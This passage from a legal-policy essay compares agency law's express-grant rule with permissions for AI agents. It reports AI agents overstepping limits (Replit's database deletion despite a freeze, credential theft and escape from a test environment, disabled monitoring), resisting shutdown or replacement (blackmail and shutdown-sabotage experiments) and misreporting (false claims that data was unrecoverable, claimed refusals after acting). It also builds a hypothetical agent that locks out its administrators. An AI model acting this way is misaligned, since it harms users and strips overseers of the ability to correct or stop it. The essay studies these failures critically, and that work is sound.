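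The cheapest time to ask the principal is when he signs the document. Suppose discussing gifts takes $50 of his lawyer's time, and there is one chance in twenty that a gift like this will ever come up. The expected benefit of the discussion is a twentieth of $4,500, or $225, so it is worth having. If the chance were one in a hundred, the benefit would be only $45, and the lawyer would do better to skip the subject. A legislature that required express words for every act a principal might dislike would force lawyers to hold hundreds of these discussions, and few clients would finish the form.

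## AI agents that inferred permission: deletion, spending and other unforeseen acts

Someone who gives an AI agent a task usually says even less than a father signing a power of attorney. A user who asks it to "tidy up my files" sets an aim but doesn't specify the means. The agent has to infer what the user would allow, and it may choose an act the user never thought to mention.

### The Replit deletion

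In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had told the agent not to change any code without his permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent still wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

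The AI agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway and recovered the data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from test ones, improve rollback and add a mode for planning without changing the code.

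Most of this account rests on Lemkin's posts and on text that the AI agent generated, though Masad confirmed the deletion.

The incident is a poor example of inferred permission because Lemkin's order was explicit. An express-grant rule matters only when the principal is silent, so it would have added nothing to his order. He needed a live database that the AI agent could not access.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of mistakes by its coding software. One user asked the AI agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and it issued a command to delete branches from the remote server, though the user might have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.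 On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Implied authority and value alignment

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with value alignment, computer scientists' term for making an AI system act according to its users' values. Both address the problem that nobody can list every acceptable act in advance. A human agent asked to get a document delivered by ten the next morning for no more than $100 may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if she reasonably thinks the post is unreliable. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

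Riedl and Desai think that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless also makes AI agents better at filling gaps in a request. But an act can pass all three tests and still exceed what the user allowed. They mention a shopping AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. The purchase was neither dangerous nor dishonest, but a request for eggs implies a price limit, and a sensible limit changes when bird flu makes eggs scarce. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises the same difficulty with a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. It is unclear which methods are off limits and when the AI agent should come back for consent.

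Agency law partly addresses unclear instructions. Under the 1958 Restatement, quoted in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The request to clean up branches had two plausible meanings, and acting on one would have destroyed work on a shared server.

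Value alignment requires an AI agent to make a good guess about what the user wants. Under an express-grant rule, however good that guess is, the agent still needs the user's express permission for the acts the rule covers.

### Deletion and backups

The worry about permanent acts applies more directly to AI agents than to the human agents for whom lawmakers wrote the rules. If a daughter sells her father's house, he loses it permanently but at least receives the sale price. Deleting a file usually gives the user nothing except disk space, and a court order cannot bring back a deleted photograph.

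In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, excluding cases in which the user had asked for the destruction. Where they could tell whether the harm could be undone, 40 per cent of the harms were at least partly permanent, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report serious harm than minor harm, so the permanent share of all such mistakes is probably lower.

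A backup can make a deletion less serious because the user can reverse it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably take this as permission to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for thirty days. Permanently deleting the image is much harder to justify from the same request. As with the furniture company's spoiled oak, the difference is how hard the mistake would be to put right.

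That harm depends on facts that the AI agent may get wrong. Replit's software reported that a recoverable database was gone, which could have led Lemkin to give up on it. Deleting something on the mistaken assumption that a backup exists would be worse. Backups also expire. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days to restore a live database, so a loss noticed on the eighth day is permanent. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10 per cent noticed only later and 8 per cent had not noticed it.

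An AI agent could reduce this danger by telling the user what it has done, because an undo tool doesn't help much if the user doesn't know there is anything to undo. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 AI agents a tool for undoing their actions, in a test where a search showed one matching record and mentioned a second. The agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

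Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an AI agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The AI agents found and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. With such a system, an AI agent hardly needs an express grant to delete a file, because the user can still reject the deletion. But the system cannot undo the disclosure of a password that has already been sent to a stranger.

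### Means the user never imagined

A father has a fair idea of what his daughter can do with his bank account, but a user has much less idea of what an AI agent can do with a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the attempt. In an example from the earlier Anthropic article, the AI agent got a sign-in error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

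Both acts served the assigned task, so they are hard to recognise as excessive. They resemble the collateral acts in the Kentucky nursing-home cases, because few people who ask for an upload would expect it to be published to the whole world. This lack of foresight is a strong reason for caution with AI agents, and it will probably get stronger as they find more ways to finish a task.

The same inventiveness makes a list of forbidden acts less useful. Zhong and colleagues point out that if a user blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files on many computers, the same thing can be done with a Python function, a search command that has a delete option, or "unlink". In 77 of their reports, restrictions covered only the product's built-in tools and not the commands an AI agent typed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, notes that AI agents look for another route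 after a user refuses permission.

A better list would name effects rather than methods. NCCUSL's list does this, since it covers the creation of survivorship rights whatever form the bank uses. "Delete anything permanently" would cover every command that does so, but something has to recognise which commands have that effect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the sorting let through 14 per cent of the tools that the ban should have stopped.

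A list of effects will also miss any effect that its author did not foresee. Anthropic's automated check avoids this by starting from the general principle that whatever the AI agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this principle would stop almost everything, because a user who wants a program repaired does not name each line to change. Anthropic therefore lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. The result resembles the ordinary-business test for partners more than NCCUSL's list.

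People may also be more tolerant of unrequested acts than such a principle assumes. Pochampally asked three computer-science students to judge pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had requested the act. In one pair, the user asked an AI agent either to move a meeting or only to report on conflicts, and the agent moved the meeting in both cases. The share of the students' votes in favour of acting fell from 81 per cent with a request to 53 per cent without one. The drop was at least 78 percentage points for each of ten AI models that judged the same scenarios. Three students cannot represent all users, but their votes suggest that a rule against every unrequested act would block some that people welcome.

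### Spending and disclosure

An overpriced purchase differs from a gift because the buyer gets something in return. The user whose AI agent spent $31.43 on eggs was in much the same position as a grocer whose manager orders too much fruit. A spending limit deals with that problem better than a requirement to name every purchase. An AI agent that adds a charitable donation at checkout is closer to what Arthur King did, since it gives away the user's money and chooses who gets it.

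The same concern arises more often when agents disclose private information. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes AI agents that handed over 124 emails after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. The emails contained Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records. The owner got nothing in return and had no say in who received them. Unlike Howard Bankerd, who lost his property, the owner still had the emails afterwards, but nobody could make the information secret again.

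The distinction that explained most of NCCUSL's list, between an exchange and a transfer to someone the agent has chosen, also applies to disclosures. An AI agent that books a flight has to give the airline the passenger's name, and it needs no special permission because the passenger gets a seat in return. It would need special permission to send the same details to a travel blog, since the passenger gets nothing for them.

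### Asking a user who is present

Unlike a father with dementia, someone using an AI agent is often at the keyboard and able to answer a question. The user does not have to foresee every act, because the agent can ask when it is about to delete the branches. Answering takes a few seconds and can prevent a permanent mistake. This removes much of the burden of an express-grant rule, except when the user has left the agent running overnight.

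The AI agent still has to recognise that it should ask. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger. Each agent could search the records and take one irreversible action. The researchers varied the search results and measured how often the agent acted. They compared 36 earlier agents with three of the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026.

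| What the search showed | Earlier AI agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matching records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier AI agents often went ahead even when the number of records showed that they might have the wrong reservation. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised reduced this from 54 to 9 per cent, but it also made most of the agents noticeably less likely to act when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

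The newest models looked up the second record and then never acted, so the problem has largely disappeared on this test. When nothing revealed the second record, however, they acted almost every time, because an AI agent cannot ask about a doubt that its tools give it no way to detect.

An AI model may also judge that it needs permission and then act without asking for it. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, though some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.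 *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a related failure, in which AI agents completed an irreversible act and then claimed to have refused.

Explicit rules worked much better. Three of the models Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97 per cent of the time when a written policy settled the question. This supports naming acts in advance, but the tests were short. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of AI agents ignoring an instruction, and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text during a long session. A better model might solve the first problem, but it cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its working text. Lemkin's freeze likewise needed something other than the AI agent to enforce it.

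### Approvals that nobody reads

If asking takes little effort, a developer may be tempted to have the AI agent ask about everything. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to the company's earlier article, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 article. These rates do not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands.

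Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 people through a research firm for a coding study and, partway through each session, put a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Only 143 people (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so owners might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

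Approving commands without reading them undermines what Fuller called the cautionary function of a formality. The click still serves the evidentiary function because it records that the user allowed the command, but like George Ferrara's initials, it does not prove that the user understood it. An unread approval may even leave the user worse off, since it can shift the blame for the loss to them.

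Yan tested standing rules as an alternative in a study of 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four subjects: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

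The third group's form resembled NCCUSL's list, but its members blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided on each action individually. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked.

| Action outside the assigned tasks | Approved by people who saw every request | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
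|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |

Part of the difference may arise because the most cautious people did not see the request for private data, since ten of the 35 people with standing rules had chosen "never" for it. This cannot explain the difference for the lounge pass, because only four people had a rule other than "ask" for spending. Even if all four had refused, 54 per cent of the group would have bought it, compared with 32 per cent of those who saw every request. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but the experiment does not show why they approved more. Nobody was spending real money, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

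The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Similarly, if a power of attorney does not mention a hot power (one that must be granted expressly), the agent has no authority to use it, and this protection does not depend on anyone paying attention later. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be busy.

Asking users less often, and about larger matters, might help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its AI agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have contained more to object to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends confirming the goal and scope before work begins and requiring approval only for risky actions. NCCUSL's form similarly requires separate initials for the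 hot powers.

An automated reviewer does not get tired, but it can make the same mistaken inference as the AI agent it reviews. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real actions that had gone too far, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention. The Maryland judges rejected much the same inference when King argued that a power to "convey" a house included giving it away.

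### Whether agency law fits

Cheong and colleagues argue that the comparison with human agents is "harder to sustain on closer inspection". Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the app's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience depend on judgment that AI agents lack. And an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. Kolt similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Riedl and Desai themselves warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent.

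This is a convincing objection to relying on an AI agent's duties. It is weaker against an express-grant rule, which depends mainly on what the principal said, not on the agent's loyalty. If duties and lawsuits restrain an AI agent less than a person, limits on its authority matter more. The user may still be able to sue the company that supplied the agent, but Cheong and colleagues note that it is hard to prove which of several companies caused a harm.

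Their point about the number of parties creates a problem for the rule, because someone has to be entitled to name the act. A developer could write "may delete files" into settings that the user never sees. That would be like letting the nursing home write the daughter's power of attorney. Permission to delete a user's files should come from the user, though a developer can reasonably add restrictions.

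Legal acts also differ from computer commands in that their effect depends on authority. If an agent gives away a house without authority, a court can often set the gift aside. A command to delete a database works whether or not anyone authorised it, so an express-grant rule for AI agents protects the user only if some other part of the system blocks unauthorised commands.

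## Does an AI that acquires power benefit itself?

NCCUSL's rule on self-benefit, section 201(b) of the model statute, applies when property passes to the agent or to someone the agent must support. Read literally, it could never apply to an AI agent, which owns nothing and has no dependants. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent whose principal sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full amount and keeps the difference. An AI agent might control an account containing the extra $1,000, but it would not own the money and has no living expenses to spend it on.

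Legal scholars used to assume that software had no interests of its own. Kolt quotes Margaret Radin, who wrote in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle", and Anthony Bellia, who wrote in 2001 that a bot is not a "utility maximizer". Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that today's AI agents pursue self-interest.

An AI agent can gain power without owning anything. Power acquisition means gaining resources, access or control beyond what the task needs. Some researchers have argued since 2008 that AI systems will tend to do this whatever their goals are.

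### Why power helps with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were careful, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviors would follow from the goal of winning at chess, without anyone programming them, because the robot can't win games while switched off and can win more with more computing power.

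On this view, computing power and passwords are useful to an AI agent for almost any purpose, as money is to a person. This is the best argument for comparing power acquisition with self-benefit. Dominick Ferrara's conflict of interest was obvious whether or not anyone knew how he planned to spend his uncle's money.

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple illustration, an AI agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door leads to a room from which it can reach B, C or D. The four outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome is behind the right door. If each ranking is a possible goal, an agent that always gets the outcome it values most will go right for three-quarters of these goals. With 99 outcomes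 on the right and still one on the left, it would go right for 99 per cent of them.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power, roughly, as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. They proved that in environments with this kind of lopsided structure, the best choice for most goals keeps more options open. Being switched off is like the left door because it leaves only one outcome.

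The theorem assumes an agent that knows its whole environment and always chooses perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the second assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extending the result to many imperfect ways of choosing. A more serious difficulty is the meaning of "most goals". The theorem counts every way of shuffling the values among the outcomes equally, but AI companies do not pick goals at random. They train models to finish the tasks that users set, and that training might produce mostly goals for which the left door is best. Researchers would need experiments to find out how often it does.

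The theorem also applies to good goals. A perfectly loyal AI agent can do more for its user with ten servers than with two, so renting eight more does not show that its goals are wrong. In *Ferrara*, the transfer itself was evidence of a conflict, because the money was of no use to the uncle once his nephew had it. Extra servers are useful to loyal and disloyal agents alike, but they make a system with mistaken goals capable of much more harm.

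Asking an AI agent for its reasons does not establish whether it benefited itself. Kolt cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what produced its answer. People also lie about their motives, so the legal test for self-benefit is where the property went.

### Experiments on shutdown and access

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional business. In the main scenario, the model had a goal that the business was about to abandon. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When there was neither a planned replacement nor a conflict over goals, none of the models threatened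 him.

Some models blackmailed an executive even when the emails said the replacement would have the same goal, which is hard to explain by devotion to the task. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and some models may have recognised the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

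Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used a simpler test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Models worked on a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

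In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested another explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without stating which mattered more. When the instructions gave the shutdown priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later found that several models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity explains much of the original result but probably not all of it.

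By 2026 there was evidence from outside such staged scenarios. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that July that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. To cheat on the test, the models stole credentials and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits Omohundro's argument well, because the models gained access that helped them pursue their goal. It is weaker evidence of self-interest, because the goal was a good score on a test that OpenAI had set.

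Genasci Smith and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, or about 16 per cent. These included attempts to deceive real people and an attempted supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The figure covers all unauthorised actions, so the rate of power acquisition could be much lower.

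Together, these results are a good reason to stop AI agents from gaining certain kinds of access without permission. They do not establish that AI agents have interests of their own, but a rule about authority does not depend on that, just as NCCUSL limited a neighbour's gifts to herself without requiring proof of greed.

### Power gained for the principal

A rule against every gain in power would make AI agents almost useless. To repair a program, an AI agent may need to install software, start a test server and get a temporary password. Each step gives it more access. If users had to authorize each one by name, they would soon approve the requests without reading them.

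The law does not treat every gain in an agent's power as self-benefit. A daughter who invests her father's savings well controls more money, but the money is still his. A manager who expands a factory controls more machines, but the owner can still dismiss her.

A better question is whether the principal can take the power back. An AI agent that works for its user seldom needs to lock the user out, but one with a mistaken goal often does, because the user is the person most likely to stop it. Exclusive control is therefore much better evidence of a conflict than additional resources are.

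There are exceptions. If a thief has stolen an administrator's password, an AI agent guarding the system may have to block that administrator for an hour. It should tell the company at once, and someone there should be able to reverse the block.

Kolt suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions promote the user's interests. Before *Ferrara*, New York's courts applied a similar presumption to agents' gifts to themselves. Kolt's presumption would suit cases of exclusive control because the user may not know why the AI agent locked everyone out. But the AI agent's explanation would need support from independent evidence, such as the system's logs. Applying the presumption in court months later also would not restore anyone's access to the system.

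### Gains to the company behind the AI agent

Another example from Riedl and Desai, an ordinary purchase, comes closer to self-benefit, though the gain goes to the company that supplies the AI agent. A user asks the agent to buy something for less than $500. It finds the item for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget but pays $25 more than necessary and never hears of the cheaper offer.

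A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, much as the daughter would if she took a commission from her father's stockbroker. Riedl and Desai argue that training an AI agent to be helpful, honest and harmless does not prevent the problem. The AI agent did what the user asked and caused no apparent harm. Its company could arrange the preference through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to the user's request. The user may never see these instructions, which generally take priority over the user's own.

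Sometimes nobody profits. Riedl and Desai also imagine an AI agent that pays extra for a phonograph because the seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals, a value the agent picked up in training. That is closer to what Arthur King did out of sympathy for his client's wife. The user may even share the value, but never agreed to spend their money on it.

In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals" because they have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what an AI agent does for its user. An AI agent that favours its developer is disloyal to the user if the developer is an outsider, but is acting for two principals if the developer counts as one. Agency law allows a human agent to act for both sides of a sale if both know about it and agree. Someone shopping with an AI agent knows that a company made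 it, but probably doesn't know what that company told it to do. Lee thinks existing agency law cannot deal with this adequately and wants to adapt it rather than abandon it.

Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon's "Buy for Me" as a real example. Amazon introduced this AI agent in April 2025 to buy products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it became part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on the customer's shopping history. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in the app and to favour its advertisers, and customers cannot see how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not identify a customer whom the agent steered to a worse deal. Still, a company's wish to make money is easier to establish than a model's motives, so the conflict-of-interest reason is better supported here than anywhere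 else in the debate about AI agents.

An express grant would protect users poorly if they could give it by ticking a box that lets the AI agent "consider our partners' offers". Agency law requires more for valid consent to disloyalty, including disclosure of the material facts. For the $450 purchase, the user would have to be shown both prices. Most users would then choose the lower one, so the deal with the seller would be worth very little.

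Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative to choose, and the user of an AI agent may never see the options it rejected. They would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, especially in fields such as finance and health care. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would forbid AI agents to benefit themselves at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

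In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Users have no good way to check whether a company keeps such a promise. But the US Federal Trade Commission has already taken action against AI companies over deceptive claims, so it may at least be able to enforce a published promise.

### Delegation and control after the task

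Section 201(a) requires an express grant before an agent can delegate her authority. AI agents delegate all the time. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, FedEx is organising its AI agents into managers, auditors and workers, and Uber has a supervising AI agent that hands out tasks such as writing and data visualisation. These arrangements need no express grant because they resemble the daughter's use of an investment manager, whom she continues to supervise. An AI agent would need one if it gave the user's passwords to another company's AI agent and stopped supervising it, much like the daughter who moves abroad and leaves her husband in charge.

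Kolt notes that a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent cannot pay for a subagent's mistakes, so users have less protection after it delegates work. That is a reason to require permission before an AI agent hands over work it will no longer supervise.

The estate-plan reason is relevant to AI agents because, although a software account has no heirs, people do arrange who will control it later. Most online accounts have a recovery address, to which the provider sends a link if nobody can sign in. Suppose a small charity asks an AI agent to tidy up its accounts, and the agent replaces the recovery address with an inbox that only it uses. Everyone can still sign in, so nobody notices. A year later the treasurer leaves without passing on the password, and the provider sends the link to the AI agent.

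The new address, like a new beneficiary on a life insurance policy, does the principal no harm at first and takes effect when it is hardest to correct. An AI agent could do something similar by choosing which system will replace it, or by scheduling a program that restores its access after someone removes it.

The comparison is limited because the charity still exists and can try to prove to the provider that the account is theirs, whereas an insured father is dead by the time anyone reads the form. The charity's choice of recovery address also doesn't usually express the kind of wish that a will does. Even so, an express-grant rule would work well here because few tasks require changing who can recover or inherit an account, so an AI agent would rarely have to ask.

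### Keeping a website running

Suppose an online shop tells an AI agent to keep its website running during a three-day sale. The shop normally uses two servers. The AI agent does three things:

- It rents six more servers on the shop's account for $200 each a month. The provider charges by the day, so they cost about $120 for the whole sale.
- It removes the administrator rights of the shop's three technicians, one of whom crashed the site last month. The AI agent is now the sole administrator.
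- It opens an account with a second provider, pays $5,000 in advance from the shop's funds and keeps the only password. The site will now stay up even if the shop's main account fails, but nobody at the shop can close the new account.

| Act | What the shop gets | Who can reverse it | Closest legal comparison | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting servers | Enough capacity for the sale | The shop, within a day | A grocer's manager ordering fruit | The task itself, up to a spending limit |
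| Becoming sole administrator | Perhaps fewer crashes | The AI agent, or the provider after checking the shop's identity | Removing a sister from a joint account | An express grant |
| Opening an account the shop cannot close | A backup | Only the AI agent, unless the second provider steps in | An agent's transfer to herself | An express grant is not enough |

Renting the servers is power acquisition only in a loose sense. The AI agent controls four times as many servers as before, but the task needed them, they are in the shop's name, and the shop can cancel them. If the agent had signed a three-year contract instead, the shop would owe $43,200 to cover a three-day sale. The size and length of that contract would make signing it an extraordinary act, even if a human employee had done it.

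The second act costs no money and involves no property. The AI agent could give a plausible reason for it, since technicians do crash websites. But requiring two people to approve each change could have protected the shop nearly as well. By removing everyone, the AI agent gained the ability to act without being overruled. A principal can normally dismiss an agent at any time, and the shop has lost that ability in practice without agreeing to give it up.

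The shop would have the same problem even if the AI agent had acted entirely for the good of the website. A system that aimed only to keep the site up would remove the technicians, and so would one that sought control for itself. The shop can avoid this by requiring an express grant for any act that takes away a person's ability to control the system.

The third act comes closest to self-benefit. The shop probably has a legal claim to the $5,000, since the money was its own. But an ordinary backup account with a password in the office safe would have kept the site running just as well. This account differs only in that nobody at the shop can close it, which is of no use to the shop and only helps keep the AI agent's work going after the shop wants it to stop.

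### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users authorise

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both deal with this problem. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, asks for good judgment where instructions don't cover a case, while models remain "faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

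Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one. Only OpenAI can change "root-level" rules. Users can override "user-level" rules, but only explicitly. Guidelines are weaker, and a model may infer from context that the user does not want them to apply. These levels closely resemble the law's distinction between acts that nobody can delegate, acts that need an express grant and acts within implied authority, although OpenAI does not use the legal terms.

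In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly accept a task's side effects, such as a larger server bill. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little, given what users could already allow. Two of the additions he reports are directly relevant to the shop. Models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act, and they must actively support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. An AI agent that followed the second rule would not remove the technicians.

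OpenAI also tells models that a guess about what someone would choose on reflection is not "a decision the user has already made". The Fourth Circuit likewise did not treat Olive Casey's probable approval of the gifts her son made as a decision she had already made.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* from a year earlier (2025) barred models from pursuing "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as a goal in its own right. That wording allows an AI agent to rent servers to keep a website up. It is less helpful with the shop's locked account, because the agent could describe that as a means of keeping the site up too. The newer rule on supporting correction and shutdown deals with the locked account better because it depends on what the agent did, not why.

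*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. Among the behaviours it gives very high priority is not seeking to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways. Applying this standard depends on what counts as authority. The word "unauthorised" does not settle whether an instruction to "keep the website running" authorises a change of administrator, which is the kind of question an express-grant rule answers.

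Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to refuse power that it should not have, even when someone offers it, so a user's express grant is not always sufficient. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, and any other instruction should be consistent with it. Some limits hold whatever a user asks for. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) singles out the requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity.

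Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. An express-grant rule fits more easily into OpenAI's approach, because a developer can check whether a user named an act. Good character may be more useful for acts that nobody thought to put in a rule. Neither company's document guarantees how a model will behave, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment showed.

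Products can apply the same idea more directly. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes AI agents that run all the time, each with its own computer. Users set goals for the agents and define what they may do on their own, and a separate check runs before the agents act. This is closer to a power of attorney than to a general request to be helpful, although it depends on users choosing their rules carefully.

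### Permission that nobody can withdraw

If the shop's owner had written "you may open an account that we cannot close", the third act would have had an express grant. There are two reasons to think such a grant should not be enough.

An express grant normally protects a principal partly because the principal can revoke it. Once the locked account exists, the owner's change of mind has no effect. The American Law Institute recognises irrevocable powers only where they protect an interest of the holder or of someone else. A lender, for example, may hold an irrevocable power to sell the borrower's property if the loan goes unpaid. The lender is not the borrower's agent, and nobody expects it to be loyal. An AI agent has no comparable interest to protect, because it has not lent the shop anything.

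The owner's permission also cannot bind other people. If the AI agent later used the account to send spam or attack another company, the shop could not stop it, and the victims would not have consented. A principal cannot authorise an agent to harm outsiders, and a system that its owner cannot switch off puts them at risk even if the owner accepted that risk.

Some businesses have good reason to put things beyond their own control. A company that fears extortion by hackers may keep backups that no employee can delete for ninety days, so that a thief with an employee's password can't delete them. The shop could set up a backup website in a similar way. The shop would need to name the arrangement expressly, limit how long it lasts, and give the power to end it to a person outside the company, such as its lawyer, rather than to the AI agent.
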